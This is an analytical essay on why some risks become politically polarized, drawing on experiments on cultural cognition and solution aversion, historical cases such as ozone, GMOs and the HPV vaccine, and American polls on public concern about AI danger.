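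The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments under photographs of fictional professors, whose book titles signalled their values. One had supposedly written *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *People Before Profit!*. The researchers matched professors to arguments at random, so a professor sometimes argued against the position readers would expect of him.

| Estimated perceived risk (1–4) | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
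|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Professors on the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Professors on the opposite sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

When hierarchical individualists saw a professor who shared their values defend the vaccine and one who didn't share them attack it, the gap between their views and those of egalitarian communitarians was about the same as among people who had read nothing. This agrees with Tesler's finding that Americans might doubt climate change less if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the researchers ran the version with professors four months after the others, so comparisons between the two halves of the table are less reliable. In that version, values and the choice of professor together explained only about 7% of the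 variation in people's answers.

The table also shows that reading the arguments made both types more worried about the vaccine and widened the gap between them, as in the invented poll of Reds and Greens. But the nanotechnology information made one side less worried, so neither pattern reliably predicts how AI warnings would affect people.

### One virus with two stories

The nanotechnology and vaccine experiments presented each risk on its own. In public debate, campaigners often link a new risk to an existing dispute. In spring 2016 Zika, a mosquito-borne virus linked to birth defects, worried Americans but did not divide them much. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues gave 2,400 adults one of three news stories about it, all with the same health information. One had a plain public-health headline, one quoted an environmental group warning that global warming could spread the virus, and one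 quoted a border-control group warning that immigrants could spread it.

The researchers combined perceived risk and personal worry into a single score, measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). After the plain story, egalitarian communitarians were 0.45 more concerned than hierarchical individualists. After the global-warming story, the gap was 0.75. After the immigration story, hierarchical individualists were more concerned than egalitarian communitarians, by about 0.2.

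That reversal is the best evidence in these experiments that a risk has no natural political side. The immigration story left the two types closer together than the plain story did, so its main effect was to change which of them was more alarmed. The global-warming story did not raise concern among egalitarian communitarians, the people most likely to sympathize with it, and it lowered concern among hierarchical individualists and hierarchical communitarians. A campaign that ties AI danger to its existing cause could likewise fail to raise concern among its supporters while lowering it among other people.

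AI could be tied to several political causes. Individualists might resist the idea that it is dangerous, because restraining AI means restraining business. People who favor hierarchy might fear a machine that defies human authority, and egalitarians might fear the power of the companies that own it. We can't predict from these values alone which group would worry most, so much may depend on which account of AI people hear first.

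The three Zika stories made no difference to support for remedies such as developing a vaccine or funding disease control. Support was already so high that a change would have been hard to detect. Still, people with different levels of fear backed much the same measures, which is the kind of agreement joint action requires.

Readers who were good at science were more divided by their group's values on some factual questions. The researchers asked whether Europe was having a Zika outbreak, which it was not. Among people moderately above average in science comprehension, those who read a story that made fear of Zika fit their group's values were 27 percentage points more likely to say yes than those whose story made it clash. Among people of average comprehension, the effect on this and two similar false statements was only three or four points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled reasoners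 are better at finding grounds for what their group believes. They cite their 2012 study of science literacy and climate change, in which the people most able to follow the science were the most divided by values. That study was a survey, so it could not show that scientific skill caused the division.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that this partly explains Republican scepticism about climate change. In their view, Republicans are put off more by the prospect of government regulation than by the prospect of a warmer planet.

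Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the researchers' main experiment, in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century and then evaluated a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The policy did not affect what Democrats believed about the temperature rise.

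Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. In an experiment on violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often the break-ins happened when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference is much larger than any in the nanotechnology experiment, but it comes from a small sample. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If half were Republicans, split evenly between two policies, each percentage would describe only 30 to 47 people. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples.

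In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) extended the idea from whether a problem exists to how much it matters. In four experiments, they found that pairing an issue with a liberal or a conservative remedy divided people over the issue's importance. Part of the division came from aversion to the remedy and part from attraction to it, since people who like a remedy have a reason to think the problem is serious. The belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense also contributed. A voter who has long wanted to restrain technology companies may therefore be too quick to accept that AI is dangerous, and her opponents may suspect this.

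Campbell and Kay did not study AI. The following conjectures apply their idea to remedies for AI danger.

| Remedy | Who might be repelled | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in developing the most capable systems | Individualists, and people who fear a rival state | It stops private enterprise and might give up a lead |
| A new federal agency | Individualists, and supporters of the party out of power | It enlarges the government and puts opponents in charge |
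| An international treaty with inspections | Nationalists, and people who expect rivals to cheat | It gives foreigners access and a say over domestic industry |
| Confining advanced AI to the military or a few licensed firms | Egalitarians and civil libertarians | It concentrates power and secrecy |

Pauses in AI development, new regulatory agencies and international treaties would probably repel more people on the American right than on the left. A campaign that presented all three as necessary if AI is dangerous could turn voters on the right against the belief that it is. A campaign to confine AI to the military or a few firms could have the same effect on the left. Legal liability for harm caused by AI might suit individualists better, because it makes companies answer for their own conduct without a new regulator.

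But a remedy that people like may be too weak. Liability law cannot compensate anyone after a permanent loss of control, and the threat of lawsuits against companies at home does not restrain a foreign government. Someone who accepted the danger because she expected a market solution might doubt the danger again if she heard that only a treaty would work. Campbell and Kay could not test this in their experiment, because they asked people about one remedy at a single moment.

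### Loyalty or different sources

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning can be explained without it. People who care only about being right can still reach opposite conclusions if they trust different sources. This is possible because, under probability theory, a listener who hears a warning should multiply the odds she gives to the danger by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger were real divided by the chance of hearing it if it were not.

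Suppose three people each think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that an AI system is dangerous, and the same scientist warns all three.

| What the listener thinks of the scientist | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Warns about everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| Usually wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 11% |

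After one warning from a scientist, listeners who began in agreement end up as much as 39 points apart because they differ on how often the scientist is right, though none of them was protecting a group. The listener who thinks the scientist is usually wrong becomes less worried. A backlash like the one Merkley and Stecula found on climate change therefore doesn't prove that people are reasoning in bad faith.

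Differences in whom people trust fit the HPV results well, because people moved towards the view of the professor who seemed to share their values. They may have taken shared values as a sign of honesty. The nanotechnology text named no source, but a communitarian who already believed that new industries often do harm could reasonably have given the paragraph on risks more weight. In the Zika experiment, readers who distrusted the environmental group could discount its claim that the virus would spread. Distrust is a weaker explanation for why the stories changed people's answers about an outbreak in Europe. Solution aversion may also be partly a matter of trust, since readers could guess that a liberal had proposed the carbon tax and so doubt the temperature forecast.

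Kahan's work on "motivated numeracy" seemed to offer stronger evidence of motivated reasoning. He and his colleagues reported that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, misreading figures that contradict their side's views, and that they are more divided than people who are less good with numbers. Later attempts to repeat the result have found a weaker effect or none. These findings weaken the claim that the best reasoners are the most biased, though they don't show that people are impartial. They are also a reason for caution about the similar pattern in the Zika experiment. Division among well-informed people doesn't prove motivated reasoning either, because Zaller's model predicts that they will divide simply because they know which side a message came from.

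Better experiments could test whether people reject evidence to protect their standing in their group or because they sincerely distrust its source. Researchers could pay participants for correct answers. This would give people who were protecting their standing a new reason to answer accurately, while those who distrusted the source would already be giving their best guess. Researchers could also measure whom people trust and then have that source deliver unwelcome news. Most people who want accuracy should move towards the source's view, while people protecting their group should keep their opinion and think less of the source. Researchers would have to measure how much trust was lost, because even an honest listener could reasonably lose some trust in a source that makes a surprising claim, since the source may be mistaken.

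The forecast for AI depends on why people resist the evidence. If they disagree because they trust different sources, doubters should change their minds when military officers or engineers they already respect report a danger, or when they see systems fail firsthand. That could be slow, but it would work even after the parties had taken sides. If they disagree out of loyalty to their group, officers and engineers who gave the warning would lose their followers' respect, and the followers would find another explanation for each failure. Solution aversion, in which people doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy, is the most hopeful case, since a different remedy might change their beliefs within weeks.

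The politicization argument assumes that once a belief marks a person's group, new evidence no longer brings the groups together. Only the loyalty explanation fully supports this assumption, but it accounts least well for the HPV results, where changing the messenger changed the gap between groups the most. The experiments better support the more modest claim that evidence can still persuade people, but has to reach them through someone they trust.

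### A trial of identity and AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is an ongoing experiment that tests whether thinking about their group changes what people want done about AI. Wang registered it in August 2026, plans to finish it on 1 November, and has published no results.

Wang plans to recruit 600 to 800 people and ask what consequences they expect from AI. Wang will then randomly assign them to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Afterwards they will answer policy questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI.

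Participants state their expectations before they reflect on a group, so the trial can show whether identity changes the remedies people want, but not whether it changes their belief in a danger. The policy questions also don't directly address loss of control.

The trial may also be too small to detect a modest effect. With 600 participants, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations in how two identity groups respond. In the Zika experiment, the global-warming story widened the gap by only 0.30 compared with the plain story, and Wang would probably miss an effect that small. The gap differed by about 0.96 between the global-warming and immigration stories, which the trial would almost certainly detect. If Wang finds nothing, identity could still have a moderate influence on what people want done about AI.

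## Why some risks divide the parties and others do not

If a risk has no natural political side, as the Zika experiment suggests, something else must determine whether it acquires one. This could be luck, if people copy whichever members of their party happen to speak first. It could also depend on who would pay to reduce the risk and what they would have to give up. An experiment with unfamiliar political issues supports the luck explanation, but the history of several real risks suggests that luck is only part of the cause.

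### Twenty new issues in ten separate groups

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,271 Americans recruited online, half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants said whether they agreed with 20 statements on subjects that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had little existing opinion.

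The researchers randomly split the participants into ten groups that knew nothing of one another. In eight groups, each person saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, then gave their own answer, which updated that information for the next person. People in the other two groups answered without seeing any information about the parties.

Without that information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. Each group had only about 230 people and the researchers used a strict test, so they could have missed small differences. With the information, the average party gap among people who identified strongly with a party rose from about 10 points to 29.

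The parties did not consistently take the same sides, however. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one group was more likely to disagree in another. Democrats in one group supported a statement about student character that Republicans opposed, and in four other groups it was the other way round. When Macy and colleagues compared the eight groups two at a time, the party more likely to agree changed in 49% of comparisons, about as often as a coin toss would give. In 20% of comparisons, the majorities in both parties switched position. (The count of 13 presumably covers only clear reversals, since 13 reversible issues could produce changes in at most 37% of comparisons.)

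The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer predicted the gap among everyone who followed, with a correlation of 0.67. The answers of people who had seen no party information predicted that gap much less accurately.

A second version had 2,310 participants, who could win $100 by predicting which party would agree more with each statement. Before predicting, they had to pick a plausible reason for their party's position. This time, the answers of people who had seen no party information predicted the outcome better than the answers of the first ten people did (0.69 against 0.42). The researchers think the extra tasks made people consider the statement itself and pay less attention to what others had said.

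The design exaggerated social influence in one respect. People learned which party agreed more but not by how much, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of fifty. In other respects the design probably understated social influence, because it left out news reports, conversations and party leaders. Richard Nixon, for example, won Republican voters over to wage and price controls when he imposed them in 1971. But leaders don't take positions at random, so partisan divisions over real risks should be more predictable than those in this experiment.

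### A cascade worked by hand

Suppose people decide one at a time whether to agree that AI could escape human control. Each person's chance of agreeing is 0.5, plus 0.1 for each earlier supporter from their own party and minus 0.1 for each from the other party, kept between 0 and 1. Democrats and Republicans take turns, and the first person happens to agree. The table gives each later person's chance of agreeing, assuming everyone after the first gives the more likely answer.

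| Turn | A Democrat agrees first | A Republican agrees first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Republican: 0.4 | Democrat: 0.4 |
| 3 | Democrat: 0.6 | Republican: 0.6 |
| 4 | Republican: 0.3 | Democrat: 0.3 |
| 5 | Democrat: 0.7 | Republican: 0.7 |
| 6 | Republican: 0.2 | Democrat: 0.2 |

If a Democrat goes first and the pattern continues, five Democrats and no Republicans have agreed after nine turns. From then on, every Democrat agrees and every Republican refuses. If a Republican goes first, the parties end up with the opposite positions, even though each person's starting opinion is the same as before.

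The pattern can break by chance. The second person is 40% likely to agree, and if she does, the two supporters cancel out and the next person's chance returns to 50%. Over many repetitions, the first supporter's party ends up in favour about 76% of the time.

Under this rule the parties always split eventually, because support from one party drives the other away. If people instead followed their own party and ignored the other, both parties would drift towards full agreement. A warning's chance of spreading across party lines therefore depends on how much people dislike hearing it from the other side. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) cites evidence that Americans' hostility towards the other party has grown over the past decade and now exceeds their affection for their own. Yet Democrats hardly changed their views when researchers told them which policies Donald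 Trump supported, so the rule may overstate how strongly people react against opponents.

### Ozone

In May 1985 scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They blamed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and hairspray. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president who disliked regulation, then had to decide whether to support a treaty restricting CFCs.

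The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) presents declassified records of the Reagan administration's internal argument over CFCs. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to cut them by half. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and warned about the cost. One sceptical White House aide complained that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party, an early attempt to make the issue a matter of identity.

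In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. Reagan sided with the State Department on every disputed point, and the White House deliberately did not publicize the decision. In September about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to reduce CFCs.

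The companies that made CFCs bore the immediate cost, and at first they resisted. Their trade group's representative later told Congress that in 1980 the industry had expected research to disprove the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but had changed its mind after taking part in an international assessment in 1986 (American Institute of Physics, *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout*, 1995). The companies also had a practical reason to accept a treaty, because without one, American courts would probably have made the government regulate American producers alone.

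Voters do not seem to have divided by party over ozone, although the evidence is indirect. Sam Oltmans, a retired government atmospheric scientist, recalls in Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that ozone was never a political litmus test. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), which presents the alarm as overblown, reports that the Senate voted 96 to 0 that year to demand a faster phase-out. Guber found that Democrats and Republicans worried almost equally about six environmental problems in 1990, but ozone was not among them.

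Perhaps voters did not divide over ozone because few were paying attention. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites a poll taken just after the treaty was signed, in which ozone ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern.

Some leaders divided later, in 1995, after Republicans had won control of Congress. Two Republican representatives introduced bills to slow or cancel the phase-out. At a hearing held by a Republican-led subcommittee, the chairman and several witnesses attacked the science, though another Republican defended the policy. By then the treaty had been in force for more than six years, the American ban was about three months away, and the industry's representative accepted the science.

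### Modified food and nanotechnology

Americans disagree about genetically modified food, but not much along party lines. In Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016), a survey of 1,480 adults, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats called it worse for health than other food. Opinion varied much more with how much people cared about the issue. Of those who cared a great deal, 75% called it worse, compared with 17% of those who cared little or not at all. Agreement between the parties did not mean that people trusted the science. Only 14% thought that almost all scientists considered modified food safe. That same year, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported a consensus that it was safe.

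Neither American party took a clear position on genetically modified food. In Europe, green parties were especially influential when it arrived, and environmental campaigners fought it. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, says that people with opposing cultural outlooks fought bitterly over it in Europe but not in the United States. A cultural division of this kind does not have to follow party lines.

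The political scientists Lynch and Vogel offer several reasons for the difference. According to the trade news site Just Food, they cite late-1990s estimates of about 1,300 biotechnology companies with 153,000 employees in the United States, compared with 485 companies with 39,000 employees in the European Union. European limits on modified crops would therefore have mostly affected foreign companies, while American limits would have hurt a large domestic industry. Britain's scandal over mad cow disease (BSE) had also made Europeans more receptive to opponents of new food technology.

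In *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, Lynch and Vogel point out that in the 1980s the politics of technological risk was generally more contentious in America than in Europe. A long-standing European tendency to fight over risk therefore cannot explain why GMOs became more contentious there. Lynch and Vogel think Europe changed its whole approach to regulating risk, especially in food.

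Kahan's laboratory experiment suggested that nanotechnology would divide Americans as they learned about it, but no visible party conflict followed. Most of the early discussion came from researchers and companies, and neither party took up the issue. The products came from many industries, and the usual proposals were safety tests and labels, which would have required little of most people. The experiment may still have accurately shown how people react to the arguments, since most people outside the laboratory probably never heard them.

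### Two vaccines

The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines make a closer comparison. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer. Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all adolescents and the HPV vaccine, at first, for all adolescent girls. Many states required schoolchildren to have the hepatitis B vaccine, and few people objected. But after the HPV vaccine was approved in 2006, legislators in dozens of states proposed requiring it, and in the following years all but one of those states rejected the requirement.

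In *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) attribute the difference mainly to choices by Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil. Merck asked for fast-track approval, which initially limited the vaccine to girls and women because the most serious known risk from HPV was cervical cancer. Newspapers and magazines were soon asking whether the vaccine would encourage promiscuity. Under ordinary review, the government would probably have approved it for both sexes within three years.

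Merck also campaigned for state laws requiring the vaccine. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, which made religious conservatives suspicious because the group was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered vaccination for school entry, but journalists discovered the contributions and the legislature cancelled his order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Although Perry belonged to the side that needed convincing, the contributions gave people a reason to doubt his motives.

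The hepatitis B vaccine had drawn less public attention. State health boards added it to the list of required vaccinations under powers that legislatures had given them earlier, and parents mostly heard about it from their children's doctors. While states were arguing about the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine. In 2015 Rhode Island used the same administrative process to require the HPV vaccine.

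Some religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose approval of the HPV vaccine if states did not make it compulsory. They were objecting to the remedy, not denying the disease. Kahan and Landrum argue that once the dispute became public, parents also began to base their trust in doctors on whether those doctors agreed with the parents' own group about the vaccine.

### Which conditions seem to matter

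| Risk | Early prominent voices | Who would bear the cost | Proposed remedy | Did opinion split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Scientists, then Reagan's officials | CFC makers | Phase out one family of chemicals | No clear party split among voters; some leaders split by 1995 |
| Modified food, United States | Companies and regulators | Large domestic industry | Labels and limits | Yes, but not by party |
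| Modified food, Europe | Campaigners and green parties | Largely foreign companies | Labels and limits | Yes, by cultural outlook |
| Nanotechnology | Researchers and companies | Many scattered manufacturers | Safety tests and labels | No visible party split |
| HPV | Merck, a women's group and a governor | Parents and girls | School requirement, through legislatures | Yes, by cultural outlook |
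| Hepatitis B | Health officials and doctors | Parents and children | School requirement, through health boards | Little |

Neither the burden a measure imposes nor the type of remedy predicts conflict well. Both vaccine requirements fell on families and made vaccination a condition of school entry, but only one caused a major conflict.

It seems to help when the first person to speak up about a risk is someone the party trusts, but it isn't enough. Reagan's support probably protected the ozone treaty from conservative attack, but Perry's support did not save the HPV vaccine requirement. Margaret Thatcher, a conservative prime minister, took climate change to the United Nations in 1989, as AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* notes. American Republicans still turned against environmentalism in the following decade.

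The explanation that best fits these cases is that a risk divides the parties when people learn about it through a public fight between groups they already recognize as opponents. People learned about the HPV vaccine this way, as Europeans did about genetically modified food. This mostly didn't happen with the hepatitis B vaccine or nanotechnology, and Reagan's cabinet argued about ozone largely in private. This would explain why it matters which body makes a decision, since legislatures hold such fights in public and health boards usually don't.

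Six cases can't prove this. Even if the four features in the table had only two possible values each, there would be 16 combinations, most of which don't appear in the table. Writers also tend to choose these examples because they know the outcomes and like the contrast. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since politicians might leave a risk to experts when they see that voters don't care about it. The vaccines are the most informative pair, but they arrived in different years and only one began as a vaccine for girls. Kahan and Landrum could only infer that Merck's campaign caused the conflict, because nobody could rerun the introduction of Gardasil without it.

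### How AI compares

AI does not yet have a fixed political side. In American polls, the party that worries more about it has already changed. We would expect this early in a cascade, when a few prominent people can still change its direction. But a public fight, which was mostly avoided over ozone and hepatitis B, is much harder to avoid over AI because it affects jobs, schools, the military and some of the world's richest companies.

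Some of the best-known warnings come from the heads of companies that build AI. They know the technology, as the CFC makers knew theirs, and a warning is more believable if it could cost the company money than if it could make it money. But people may suspect these executives of wanting rules that hold back smaller competitors. Some critics similarly suspected Merck of rushing to dominate the market before a rival HPV vaccine arrived.

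A limit on the few companies that can build the most capable systems would be narrow, like the limit on CFCs. But it would be harder to accept, because CFC makers could sell replacement chemicals, while a company forbidden to build a more powerful AI has no obvious replacement to sell. Economists also could not easily repeat the calculation that helped persuade Reagan's officials. If one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, their estimates of the benefits of preventing it differ by a factor of 100,000.

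Governments could let a body like the vaccine boards make technical decisions about AI without a new public vote on each one. But a legislature would first have to create that body, and the parties could fight over it then. Citizens could also fairly object that decisions with such large consequences should not be made with so little public debate.

Another approach is to act before the parties take sides, as governments did with the ozone treaty. By the time Republicans in Congress attacked the phase-out, companies had spent years preparing for it and other countries had made the same commitment. An early limit on AI might survive a later partisan attack for similar reasons, but only if companies had adapted to it by then. If it were still causing them to lose large profits, they would have a strong reason to help the party that promised repeal.

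## What American polls show about party differences over AI danger

On 17 September 2026, two American news sites described the same Politico poll about AI in nearly opposite terms. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) emphasized division, while The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that both sides had the same fear. The poll supports both accounts. Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but they differed by 14 percentage points on whether to pause its development. Across other polls, the party gap ranges from almost nothing to about 60 points, depending on whether pollsters ask about the danger, the pace of development, the remedy or the people in charge.

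### How Republicans stopped being the more worried party

Measuring whether the parties have moved apart requires repeating a question with the same wording. Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the full series.

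| "More concerned than excited" | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so the reversal is not visible in that number alone. The parties moved 20 points relative to each other in those three years. They moved 30 points in nine years on whether global warming had begun, so opinion on AI has been shifting faster, although the gap is still small.

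Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Zaller's model would predict this if committed liberals and conservatives follow politics more closely and so hear more from their leaders, but Pew's figures don't show how closely respondents follow politics.

A second pollster found a similar rise on the left. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry rose by 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats.

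People may also worry more about AI when the other party is in power. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats overtook them after Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by March of that year, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Someone who trusts the government to control AI has less reason to fear it. If the party in power were the main cause of the gap, the gap should reverse again under a Democratic president. That would make AI unlike climate change, which has worried Democrats more than Republicans under presidents of both parties. But the party in power can't be the whole cause, because the gap started to narrow in 2024, when Biden was still in office.

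Pew's question measures people's general mood about AI, so a rise in concern is weak evidence that more people fear losing control of it. Much of the new concern among Democrats could be about work. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share stayed near 70%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household.

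### Fear that AI could destroy humanity

Polls about the worst outcomes point to the same reversal, but less reliably. In May 2023, 70% of 2020 Trump voters and 60% of 2020 Biden voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humankind (Papadopoulos, 2023, *61% of Americans believe AI threatens civilization, reveals new poll*). In April 2025, a poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found more concern among Democrats, 60% of whom believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, compared with 53% of Republicans. The gap seemed wider by October 2026, when 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

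These three results can't be treated as a trend. People can agree that AI "could" threaten humankind much more easily than they can call extinction a high risk, and the first poll compared voters for two candidates while the others compared supporters of two parties. We can reasonably conclude that Republicans were once the more fearful party and no longer are, but not that the gap has grown from 7 points to 16.

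Even within one poll, the gap between the parties depends on which risk levels the analyst groups together. Politico's pollsters offered respondents several levels of risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze reports the share who chose each of the top three levels, and these shares can be added together, starting with the highest level.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap |
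|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| Significant or higher | 34% | 43% | 9 points |
| Moderate or higher | 61% | 72% | 11 points |

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports the last pair as 60% and 70%, apparently rounded. In a poll of about 2,000 adults, chance could produce a gap of up to five points between the two candidates' voters, so the 11-point gap is probably real.

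A writer could accurately cite the first row to say that the two sides agree, or the last row to say that they differ. The last row is more relevant to shared recognition, because people can want to prevent destruction without thinking it is almost certain. It also shows that most voters on the less worried side see a substantial risk. But a "moderate" risk might mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another.

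Combining mild and strong answers can also hide a gap between the parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) calls AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats consider it risky for society. Those figures combine "somewhat", "mostly" and "very" risky. When the university combined the same three levels for benefits, Republicans were 10 points more likely than Democrats to consider AI beneficial. The parties may therefore agree that AI is risky but disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

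The gap between the parties also depends on the kind of harm. In the October poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap almost twice as large as the one on extinction. In two surveys from June and July 2026, described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment, but only 9 points more likely to expect it to harm privacy or children's safety online. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about inequality and the environment, so they may have applied their existing positions to AI, much as readers in the Zika experiment did when a story linked the virus to global warming.

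### Speed and human control

People who believe AI is dangerous may not think the danger is urgent. Pollsters usually come closest to measuring urgency when they ask whether AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64% of Americans said it was. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats held this view, but only about half of Republicans did. This gap of 20 points or more is larger than most party gaps on whether the danger is real.

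Republicans might find the pace acceptable because they expect the danger to come later, because they see more benefits, or because they don't want to fall behind China. Respondents could also choose "too fast" out of a general dislike of AI, such as someone who hates chatbots in schools but has no opinion about extinction. To measure urgency separately, pollsters would have to identify people who already see a danger and ask them when they expect it.

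In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most supporters of each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This shared aim is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that people recognize a danger, since hardly anyone would want AI to escape human control, whether or not they thought it likely.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) measures opinion about the danger more directly. In June 2026, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI systems and that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed. But the statement combines two claims, and the pollsters gave no argument against either. A voter who thought the risk was small but saw no harm in Congress looking into it would probably have agreed too.

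### Regulation, pauses and bans

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, though the majority is larger among Democrats. Annenberg asked the same question twice in 2026, mostly of the same people. Between the winter and summer surveys, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation.

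Eichen and colleagues had found a smaller gap in April 2025, when 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. They concluded that the parties were "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, income, age and ideology. But a test of whether the parties disagree shouldn't control for ideology. Most American liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for it removes much of the division between the parties.

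People are more evenly divided on a pause. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause AI development and 28% wanted to continue it, compared with 44% and 40% of Trump voters. Much of the 14-point gap in support for a pause may come from different views of the danger. If only people who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause, then about 81% of the Harris voters who saw that risk wanted one (58 out of 72). At the same rate among worried Trump voters, 49% of all Trump voters would have wanted a pause. On that assumption, 9 of the 14 points come from Trump voters seeing less danger, and 5 come from lower support for a pause among those who do see it. The assumption is crude, since some people want a pause to protect jobs, and it could only be tested with a breakdown of each respondent's answers.

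The result of Politico's poll also depends on the options it offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown to either a pause or carrying on as before.

The AI Policy Institute tested three pairs of options on the same 1,007 likely voters. "Guardrails" meant mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models. The "ban" would temporarily outlaw building systems more powerful than existing ones.

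| Choice | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, when the alternative is no regulation | 77% | 82% | 5 points |
| Ban, when the alternative is no regulation | 56% | 73% | 17 points |
| Ban, when the alternative is guardrails | 18% | 26% | 8 points |

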